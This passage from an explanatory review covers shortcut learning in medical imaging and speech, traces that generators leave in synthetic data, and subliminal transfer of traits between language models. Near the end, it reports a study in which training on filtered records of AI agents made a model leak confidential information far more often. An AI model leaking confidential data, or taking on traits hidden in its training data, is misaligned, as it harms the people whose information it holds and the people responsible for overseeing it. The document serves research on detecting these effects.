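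Networks did much better, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia when trained on X-rays without the rectangle. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so those facts alone don't explain the result. Networks trained on intact X-rays also relied on the surroundings. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

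Some of the cues these networks used may be medically sound. The heart and the fluid that can collect around the lungs both lie outside them, and showing the networks the whole rectangle restored much of their accuracy. But when the lungs were removed, the heatmaps also highlighted the edges of the image, where the researchers could see no reason for it. In intact images, a pacemaker made the networks more likely to report an enlarged heart. A pacemaker is easy to see in the image, so a developer has some chance of noticing that cue.

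A neural network can identify the hospital that took an X-ray from most parts of the image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network identified the source of X-rays from the two largest collections with over 99.9 per cent accuracy. Metal markers that technicians place on the patient made this easier, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of X-rays from one hospital, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

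The hospital was a useful cue for pneumonia because 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on a mixed test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

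Zech and colleagues then built training sets of equal size that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When 5 per cent of each hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana set. Only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia had changed, so this is the firmest evidence among the medical cases that a network relied on such a cue. The Indiana set had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the size of the fall there is uncertain.

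Hidden cues can also exist within one hospital. A network identified with perfect accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from a ward or from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed. Although this difference was not subtle, the researchers noticed it only when they went back through the images by hand.

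In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained one network to detect hip fractures in X-rays and another to identify the scanner model. The fracture network had an AUROC of 0.78, and the scanner network had an AUROC of 1.00. To find out what the fracture network relied on, they tested it on about 400 X-rays, half with fractures and half from similar patients without them. It scored 0.76 when they matched the two groups by age and sex, and 0.67 when they also matched BMI, pain and recent falls. When they added the scanner, the department and other details of the hospital visit, it scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

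Only the test patients changed, not the network, so most of its original accuracy must have come from the matched variables. However, a hip-fracture model from another group, Gale and colleagues, kept an AUROC of 0.99 when the researchers ran a similar test on it. That test was less strict because they had fewer variables to match.

In speech recordings, a model can use silence as a cue, much as it can use the background in radar data. A clinician would instead judge how the patient speaks. Y.-L. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model could detect Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from the silent parts of patients' recordings in the Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cited this result in *All I Hear is Noise?* and looked for the same effect in five other collections. They used a speech detector to cut out the speech and trained a classifier on what remained. They measured its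 performance with the weighted F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a perfect value of 1.

Models given only silence did best on TORGO, a collection of recordings of speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used to speak. They scored between 0.82 and 0.90 with three ways of turning sound into numbers, and each time they beat models given the full recordings. Loudness was the most important feature in the full recordings, and it can depend on the distance to the microphone. Evening out the volume did not remove the cue, since models given only silence then scored 0.92. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test group must have been about three people.

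UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma tried to predict the recording site rather than a diagnosis. Using silence alone, they scored up to 0.89. A model can therefore identify the site from silence, and this becomes a shortcut for diagnosis whenever patients and healthy volunteers record in different places.

The results for depression and Parkinson's disease are less clear. Models using only silence scored 0.66 to 0.74 for depression, about the same as with full recordings, but always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In one Parkinson's collection, silence did much worse than full recordings, at 0.46 to 0.59 against 0.74 to 0.87. In the other, silence did nearly as well, at 0.65 to 0.71 against 0.69 to 0.75, even though the protocol specified the same equipment and surroundings for everyone. Filtering out background noise lowered the silence scores there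 to between 0.48 and 0.62, which suggests that the noise carried some of the information.

The audit shows that some of these collections contain shortcuts, but Jouaiti and Ma note that it doesn't show how much of the usual accuracy comes from them. They also didn't test whether listeners could tell patients from volunteers by the silences, so some of the cues may be audible. The first second of a recording often contains setup noise or the experimenter's voice. The silences may also contain some real medical information, because dysarthria affects breathing and a speech detector can leave breaths in the segments it marks as silent.

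### Unfamiliar cues that may be valid

A model that succeeds without the evidence an expert would use may have found a sign of disease that experts don't know. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Hemelings and colleagues covered the disc in photographs of the eye, and networks still detected glaucoma well. The networks might have recognised the camera or found damage elsewhere in the eye.

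Sourget and colleagues tried the same thing on 1,345 photographs from a different collection. Their networks had an AUROC of 0.58 with the disc covered, 0.44 with a rectangle around it covered, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. The networks appear to use the right evidence, though covering the disc cannot expose a shortcut within it. Doctors look at the proportions of the structures in the disc, because disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two patient groups, the networks trained on discs separated the groups perfectly. These networks were apparently using size, a mistake clinicians sometimes make too.

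Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images such as chest X-rays. Race was the label, so the networks presumably used something in the image that correlates with it, which is not in itself a shortcut. A diagnostic model would be taking a shortcut if it used race to predict a disease only because one group had more cases in the training data.

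Newer models still carry information about sex, age and race. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for these traits in the embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a network represents images) of recent image models, some of them built for chest X-rays. They ran 13 detection methods, but three gave false alarms every time on data that contained no such information. Of the other ten, between two and five detected each trait, depending on the model and dataset. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025) examines similar signatures of the hospital in foundation models for microscope slides. Developers build many diagnostic models on one foundation model, so a cue in its embeddings can become a shortcut in all of them.

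A trait can be present in an embedding without affecting any diagnosis. Cajas and colleagues overlook this distinction in discussing the hip-fracture study, where the network predicted the scanner perfectly. They write instead that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly. The evidence that the fracture model relied on such details came from matching the patients.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. Its predictions were moderately accurate, and it came with heatmaps that Fraser calls spurious. Diet probably correlates with something else that affects the X-ray, such as the patient's age, build or clinic, since beans are unlikely to leave a mark on the knee. A network can therefore predict better than chance even when the obvious explanation for its success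 is wrong.

High accuracy on held-out data doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut or made a discovery, because both produce it. An expert's surprise at the cue doesn't show this either, since a new sign of disease would also be surprising. Heatmaps show where a cue is, but they couldn't be used to distinguish the right cue from the wrong one in the glaucoma case because both were in the same place.

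A control can distinguish between explanations for a network's accuracy because it removes one and leaves the others. When researchers match patients by scanner, the scanner no longer predicts fractures, so a network that still detects them must be using something else. Testing the network in a different setting also helps, because accidental associations, such as the one between Mount Sinai and pneumonia, tend to differ from place to place, while a disease should look much the same everywhere.

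Controlling for variables and testing in a new setting can each partly fill gaps in the other's evidence. Researchers can control only for variables they have thought of and recorded. Generative models may widen that range of variables. *RoentMod* (2026), for example, describes one that modifies X-rays to expose shortcuts. Testing in a new setting can reveal cues nobody thought of, but some shortcuts still work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model could use either and pass an external test. They concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of the disease.

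A poor result in a new setting doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because a real sign can look different under new conditions. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on the lungs alone, yet on X-rays from another hospital these networks scored no better than 0.60 for any of the five conditions. Shaya's vehicle-only network also failed in new scenes. The experiment by Zech and colleagues is more convincing than most because they varied the pneumonia rates in the training data as a control, then tested in a new setting, Indiana.

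The new setting also has to resemble the one where people will use the model. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since other hospitals use tubes too, it could do well in external tests and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, the ones who need the diagnosis.

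## Traces that generators leave in synthetic data

In the radiology and radar cases, models picked up on scanners, hospitals and patches of grass. Models trained on synthetic data can pick up on the generator in the same way. One program produces all the data, so the same small regularities appear throughout. A regularity that real data lacks is a generator trace. People rarely notice these traces, but a classifier can separate generated photographs from real ones almost perfectly.

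### Where the traces come from

Many image generators compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in steps until it has as many cells as the picture has pixels. They often do this by transposed convolution, which spreads each number over a small patch of the larger grid and adds up the overlaps. If each patch is three cells wide and neighbouring patches start two cells apart, the cells along a row alternate between receiving one contribution and two. Training can adjust the weights to even this out, but a faint checkerboard often remains. Many newer generators compute a compressed version of the picture, which a second network, the decoder, turns into pixels. A generator uses the same decoder for every picture, so patterns the decoder introduces can appear in all of them.

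A faint checkerboard is hard to see but easy to find with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of regular waves. Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (2024), used it to map the traces of two generators. For each one they took 5,000 synthetic and 5,000 real images and computed

trace = average of log |*F*(synthetic image)| − average of log |*F*(real image)|,

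where *F* is the Fourier transform. If the two sets had the same fine structure, the result would be close to zero everywhere. For BicycleGAN, an older type of generator, it showed a clear grid of peaks, which the researchers put down to transposed convolution. For Palette, a diffusion model (a network that builds a picture by removing noise in steps), the grid was fainter, but there were other repeating patterns. They had trained each generator separately for two classes of image, and the patterns also differed between the classes.

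Simulators leave coarser traces because they take their objects and surfaces from a library, so the same tree or stretch of asphalt appears in thousands of pictures, like the 20 cars in Ng's video game. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) compared a set of about 4,700 rendered images with one of 9,000. The larger set showed the same 3D models from more closely spaced angles. The extra pictures of the same objects did not change test accuracy significantly.

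Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to its probability. Common settings exclude the least likely tokens, which makes rare words rarer than in human writing. Further training on preferred answers can make certain phrases more common and sentence rhythm more even. Lists of numbers also contain traces. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that when the language model Qwen2.5-7B continued sequences with numbers from 0 to 999, some numbers came up much more often than others, mostly ones with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. The pattern isn't noticeable in a single list of ten numbers but is plain in a chart of 30,000 lists.

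### When a trace becomes a shortcut

A generator's trace can become a shortcut to the label only when some classes contain a larger share of that generator's images than others, as with the hospital's generated tumour scans. Even then a model may not use the trace, and at least one audit has found a trace that no model used.

Whether an image is synthetic often comes to predict its label because a developer has added synthetic images to a rare class. Suppose class A has 900 real images, and class B has 100 real and 800 synthetic ones, so that the classes are the same size. The rule "synthetic means B, real means A" correctly labels all 900 images of A and 800 of B, or 94.4 per cent of the total. When the model is deployed, every image is real, so the rule labels every image A, including those that belong to B.

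Accuracy on a held-out test set from the same mixture would also be 94.4 per cent. Accuracy on real images could look reassuring too, because if B makes up a tenth of them, as in the original collection, a model that always answers A is 90 per cent accurate. To see the failure, the developer has to check the accuracy for B separately, on real images.

An actual model would also use what is in the picture. Suppose a visible cue is right 90 per cent of the time for each class. In the real training images, it points to B in 90 of the 100 images of B and, wrongly, in 90 of the 900 images of A. So a real image with the cue for B is as likely to be an A as a B. If a model can perfectly tell real images from synthetic ones, adding the 800 synthetic images doesn't change those odds. The synthetic images could still teach the model what B looks like, but if the trace is an easy cue, the model has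 little error left from which to learn harder ones, as in Shah and colleagues' tests.

Giving both classes the same share of synthetic images restores the original nine-to-one imbalance. Eight-ninths of B is synthetic, so A would need 7,200 synthetic images to go with its 900 real ones, for a total of 8,100 images against B's 900. To balance the classes without making synthetic origin a clue to the class, the developer must drop most of the real images of A or give B more weight in training, and neither requires synthetic images.

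Giving each class the same share of synthetic images doesn't always prevent the shortcut either. *From Fake to Real* (2023) gives the example of a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. To stop a model from relying on the background, a developer adds synthetic landbirds on water and synthetic waterbirds on land. With equal shares, provenance alone doesn't predict the class. But a synthetic image with water usually shows a landbird, while a real one usually shows a waterbird, so a model that detects provenance can combine it with the background to identify the class. The paper proposes training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards, so that provenance is constant within each stage and can't help the model.

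Adding synthetic images to one class is a familiar enough practice that researchers simulate it. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023) cut the number of real images of one skin disease from 200 to 100, 50 or 25 and replaced those it removed with generated ones. In the most extreme version, seven-eighths of the class was synthetic, almost the same share as in the example above.

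Adding generated images of a rare class to the training data does not always do harm. In *Solar synthetic imaging* (2024), a classifier of pictures of the Sun recognised one rare class in 30.1 per cent of cases without generated images and in 81.9 per cent with 600 of them. For another rare class, accuracy rose from 7.1 to 29.1 per cent. Such gains are evidence against reliance on generator traces only if all the test images are real, because the traces would also help a model classify generated test images. In a test with pictures of faulty welds, *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* reports almost the same accuracy for adding synthetic images as for two simpler methods, repeating the rare real images and penalising errors on them more heavily.

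### An experiment with security labels

Wimmer and colleagues tested the problem on an industrial task. A company sells holographic labels that prove a product is genuine. Peeling a label off exposes a diagonal grid pattern, and the product then no longer counts as genuine. Customers scan the label with a phone, and a network checks the scan for the grid. The researchers had about 240,000 training scans of intact labels but only 20,000 of peeled ones.

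The researchers trained BicycleGAN and Palette to turn a factory picture of a label into a realistic phone scan, using separate models for intact and peeled labels. They then trained the checking network on different combinations of real and synthetic scans and tested it on about 29,000 real scans. The table gives accuracy in per cent for scans cropped to the hologram, averaged over five runs.

| Intact scans in training | Peeled scans in training | Accuracy on intact labels | Accuracy on peeled labels |
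|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99 | 84 |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12 | 98 |
| Palette | Real | 42 | 96 |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99 | 69 |
| Palette | Palette | 88 | 73 |

The networks trained on a mixture called most intact labels peeled. With uncropped BicycleGAN images, the network called every label peeled, which is what the rule "real means peeled" would predict. (For Palette, the paper gives an average over the two classes of 76 per cent, but the separate figures average 69.)

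The comparison with the last two rows is strong evidence that the networks used whether a scan was real or synthetic. The mixed sets contained synthetic scans of intact labels from the same generators, but their scans of peeled labels were real, which made these sets closer to the test data than the fully synthetic ones. If the networks had been detecting the grid, the real scans should have helped.

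The experiment doesn't show which difference between real and synthetic scans the networks used. They could have used the peaks in the Fourier transform or the slight blur in BicycleGAN's images. Wimmer and colleagues suspect that the traces also hurt the networks trained only on synthetic scans, since each class had its own pattern. That may explain some of the lost accuracy, but these networks still classified most real scans correctly, so they can't have relied mainly on the traces.

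Both generators' images looked convincing at first glance, though the researchers thought Palette's were slightly better. Palette also had a better Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure that uses a neural network to assess how closely generated images match real ones. Lower scores are better, and Palette scored about 11 for both classes, against 23 and 36 for BicycleGAN. But the networks trained only on Palette's images did no better than those trained only on BicycleGAN's. Palette's good score may come partly from copying, since some of its peeled labels had the grid in the same place as the training images.

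The researchers then tried to remove the traces with two methods from research on fake images. One subtracts the average difference between the Fourier transforms of synthetic and real images from each synthetic image. The other removes the peaks. Neither method removed the traces, and removing peaks also changed the images' colour and brightness. With BicycleGAN's images in both classes, average accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 81 per cent after subtracting the average difference and to 57 per cent after removing peaks. With Palette's images, it fell from 81 per cent to 65 and 56 per cent respectively.

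In the mixed sets, subtraction raised BicycleGAN's average from 56 to 62 per cent, although the paper describes both removal methods as making the results worse. The paper's figures for Palette's mixed sets after removal are identical to BicycleGAN's, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored. The paper tested only two removal methods, and a better one might succeed.

### Detectors that learned the file format

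Some classifiers are trained to separate generated images from real ones, for instance to catch fake news photographs. These classifiers should use generator traces, because the label they predict is whether an image was generated. Their shortcuts come from how people saved the image files.

Most photographs on the web are JPEGs. The format saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint marks in the image. Researchers often save generated images in a lossless format, which keeps every pixel unchanged. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes datasets in which all the real images are JPEGs and all the generated ones are lossless. A detector can do well on such a dataset by checking for compression marks, but it would then misclassify a generated image as real if someone saved it as a JPEG.

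In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, had learned from differences in compression and image size. When they removed both differences from the data, the detectors performed much better on compressed images. Performance on images from other generators also changed significantly, so earlier comparisons of how well detectors generalise may have partly measured file formats.

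Researchers working on detectors soon began to correct for this. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* gives separate results for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images, and some of the detectors behaved differently on the two. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a corrected part of GenImage, in which the generated images have about the same JPEG quality as the real ones, and a test set that stores both kinds uncompressed. It also controls for subject matter by testing on images generated from descriptions of the real ones. A high score on the original GenImage is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises generated images. A developer who runs a two-sample classifier test on synthetic training data can likewise end up measuring a difference in file format that is easy to remove.

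### Subliminal learning

Besides pointing to a label, traces in a language model's output can change how another model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on the data then acquires the trait.

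Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the best-known version of the experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and think about it all the time, and had it continue 30,000 short sequences of numbers. After discarding answers that weren't correctly formatted lists of numbers, they kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a student on these lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. A control student trained on numbers from a model without the instruction. The researchers then asked both students for their favourite animal.

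When a teacher favoured an animal, students trained on its numbers named that animal more often than control students did in most cases, as Cloud and colleagues had found. The same happened with politicians, and the effect was sometimes large. One control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78 per cent. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect was weaker when students trained on chess moves instead of numbers, and Ministral, a French model, showed almost none.

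The trait is hard to detect in the numbers, though how often each number appears can carry much of it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher with a preference from the control lists, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. They conclude that no particular number carries the preference, which is too strong as a general claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's answers but did not depend on the numbers around it. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family. A classifier that finds no difference may therefore be too weak to detect one.

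### Why a shared starting model matters

The number experiment worked when the teacher and student started as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues concluded that this was necessary. They also ran a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain the effect. A network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, with no training on the extra outputs. The student starts with the teacher's initial weights and learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, although its training included no digits or labels.

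This is possible because both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, which also alters its extra outputs. To match those outputs, the student has to change its own layers in a similar way, and that improves its digit outputs too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this for the case in which the teacher is a single small training step away from the shared starting point. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to close this gap changes its weights by

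*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether *s* points the same way as Δ, multiply the two together:

Δ · *s* = *η* |*J*Δ|².

The result contains a square, so it can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any input, including noise or numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or sideways, but never backwards. If Δ was the step that made the teacher better at recognising digits, the student gets better too, or at least no worse.

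If the student starts with different weights, it has a different *J*. The product is then no longer a square and can be positive or negative, so the guarantee fails, though the theorem does not rule out transfer between different models. The theorem also covers only one small step, whereas actual training takes many, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. In the number experiment, the student is trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, not on the teacher's output probabilities.

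Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point between teacher and student matters, using pairs of Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They measured the probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal and counted the training runs in which this probability was higher than in every control student. They repeated this with models of different sizes and with pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model.

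| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (per cent) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, so the trait can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor design. The transfer is usually much weaker between such models, though, and the medians exclude unsuccessful runs. A few pairs of different models reached large gains, up to 61 points when both starting weights and data order differed. The largest effects in Pythia often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

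Starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token instead of from the numbers it generated. The trait then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage. But the list includes the probabilities of the animal names. When the researchers removed the names from the training signal, in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the effect shrank sharply, so part of it came from the names rather than from a hidden signal.

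Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, found that the transfer of abilities, like that of hidden traits, depends on which models are paired. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that various models had written without a prompt. Its own text improved its scores on reasoning, mathematics and code the most. Text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B came second, ahead of text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training. Text from a Llama model helped least and often did harm. Qwen's text was not simply better, since a Llama student did not benefit from it in the same way.

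These results support the view that the effect of synthetic data depends on both the model that generates it and the model trained on it. They don't confirm the theorem, because Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in size and so can't have started from the same weights, and because the researchers did not measure whether training moved the student towards the teacher. The researchers also did not test whether the student acquired any unwanted traits along with the abilities.

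### How fragile the effect is

Later experiments have produced conflicting results about when subliminal learning occurs. Much of the dispute concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how many independent directions it can change the model in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA.

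In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong in both.

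LoRA is therefore not necessary, and the title of the earlier paper is wrong. But in each case Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest effect while the student still wrote coherent text, so a developer who picks a rate for other reasons may see a weaker effect.

The number of distinct lists mattered more than the length of training. At high ranks, 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but that memorising gets harder with every new list, while a preference for cats is one simple change that helps to predict them all. Marty and colleagues similarly argue that more data makes a network more likely to learn a more complicated cue. A pilot run on a small sample of a synthetic dataset can therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on.

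Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One student was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving model. It named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9 per cent without it, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because they used the same prompt in training and testing. Someone who tests a student under a different prompt could wrongly conclude that it has picked up nothing.

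The effect also varies with the model and the trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found it in only one of four models, and it did not appear when the trait was a whole statement, such as a belief that AI is superior to humans, instead of a single favourite. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through data for eight further tasks, but all eight tests used Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for most of the positive results.

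Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it shows no effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search method that works out the teacher's instruction from the data alone. The method approximately recovered the instruction even from data that had hardly changed the behaviour of the two Llama students trained on it. Another student, or the same one trained with different settings, might pick up the trait from that data.

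### Hidden traits in records of AI agents

Ordinary text can carry a trait in more ways than lists of numbers can. In what Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday requests, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference. Student models from other families still acquire it. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found subtle signs of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify. The students may therefore have learned from meaning in the ordinary way, in which case the result may not challenge the idea that teacher and student must be related.

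In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) looked for a similar effect in synthetic records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written some harmful steps, such as interfering with another program. In an invented workplace scenario, the trained model leaked confidential information in 24.9 per cent of trials, compared with 4.6 per cent before training.

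Removing the harmful steps from the records barely changed the rate, which was still 24.6 per cent. Training on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5 per cent, and training on a public dataset of tool use gave 7.3 per cent. So some of the increase comes from training on any tool use, and more comes from training on Gemini's records, even the harmless ones. The further rise from 15.5 to 24.6 per cent must come from something that remained after the harmful steps were removed.

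Dixit attributes this effect to traces of the intent behind the records, spread thinly across all their steps, but did not test whether those traces lie in the wording or the order of the steps. The filtered records may also differ from the harmless ones in more ordinary ways, because they are the remains of a different course of action. The theorem about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect the effect, since Gemini and Llama are separate model families.

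The choice of generator also affected the leaking rate, which was 11.0 per cent instead of 15.5 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmless records for the same tasks. That difference is only just outside the margin of error. These differences did not show up in general safety tests, where all the fine-tuned models had got worse by similar amounts. In separate tests for scheming against developers, none of the models misbehaved. The leaking result comes from one student model and one version of the scenario, and different wording could give different rates.

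## When a synthetic training set can replace a real one in theory

If a model is trained only on synthetic data, any guarantee about its accuracy on real data depends on assumptions about how the two kinds of data are related. In theory, it is enough to assume that the synthetic labels are correct and that the synthetic data covers the real cases.

Labels count as correct here if a given input has the same chance of each label in the synthetic data as in the real data. Ng's house prices from Detroit and New York don't meet this condition. Generated images don't meet it either if the generator draws a jaguar when asked for a leopard, because the picture is still labeled "leopard".

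In the theory, coverage means that the generator has some chance of producing every input that can occur in real data. This is stricter than the coverage scores used in practice, which count the real cases that have a synthetic example nearby. The theory also considers the size of that chance, which is expressed by the density ratio.

### The density ratio

The density ratio at an input is the density of real data there divided by the density of synthetic data. A ratio of 4 means that such inputs are four times as common in real data as in synthetic data. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove that if *w* is the largest ratio anywhere, then

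real error ≤ *w* × synthetic error.

A set of inputs that makes up 1 per cent of the synthetic data can make up at most *w* per cent of the real data, so a model that gets 1 per cent of the synthetic data wrong can get at most *w* per cent of the real data wrong.

Suppose each case is a single number, and real cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If synthetic cases are spread evenly from 0 to 4, they are a quarter as dense, so the ratio is 4. A model that errs on 1 per cent of synthetic cases errs on stretches of the line totalling 0.04 in length. If those stretches all lie between 0 and 1, the model is wrong on 4 per cent of real cases, which is the most the formula allows. If they all lie above 1, it makes no mistakes on real cases.

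Suppose the synthetic cases run only from 0 to 0.8. The ratio is infinite in the last fifth of the real range, because no synthetic cases fall there. A model with no synthetic error can still be wrong about every case between 0.8 and 1, and these make up 20 per cent of the real cases. More data from the same generator would not help. With the wider generator, a developer could guarantee a real error of at most 1 per cent by reducing the synthetic error to 0.25 per cent.

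Making the generator too wide also weakens the guarantee, and the effect multiplies across properties. If ten independent properties each vary over twice their real range, *w* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and even a 0.1 per cent error on synthetic data guarantees nothing about the error on real data. Domain randomisation widens data in this way and has still worked in experiments, presumably because a model's mistakes rarely all fall on realistic inputs.

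A better training method can't make up for a gap in coverage without further assumptions. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that the labels outside the training range could be anything, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with two problems that produce identical training data. Suppose two hospitals differ only in the 20 per cent of patients who score between 0.8 and 1 on some measure, all of whom are ill in one hospital and healthy in the other. A generator that stops at 0.8 produces the same training set, and so the same model, for both. Any prediction the model makes in the gap is right for one hospital and wrong for the other, so its two error rates there add up to 20 per cent, and in at least one hospital it is wrong about 10 per cent of patients or more.

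Full coverage does not make every task learnable either. An earlier result seemed to show that learning could be impractically slow even with a ratio of no more than 2. Pagnoni and colleagues reply that its proof uses labels with no pattern, which nobody could learn efficiently even from real data.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

An older bound does without both assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model trained on one kind of data and used on another. For synthetic and real data, their result is

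real error ≤ synthetic error + ½*d* + *λ* + a sampling term.

Two models of the type being trained may disagree with each other at different rates on synthetic and real inputs. The term ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of such models. The term *λ* is the lowest sum of synthetic and real error that any single model of this type can achieve. If *λ* is large, no model of this type does well on both kinds of data.

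The proof compares the trained model with that best joint model. The trained model's real error is at most the joint model's real error plus the rate at which the two disagree on real data. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than the rate at which they disagree on synthetic data. They can disagree on synthetic data only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. Combining these bounds gives the first three terms.

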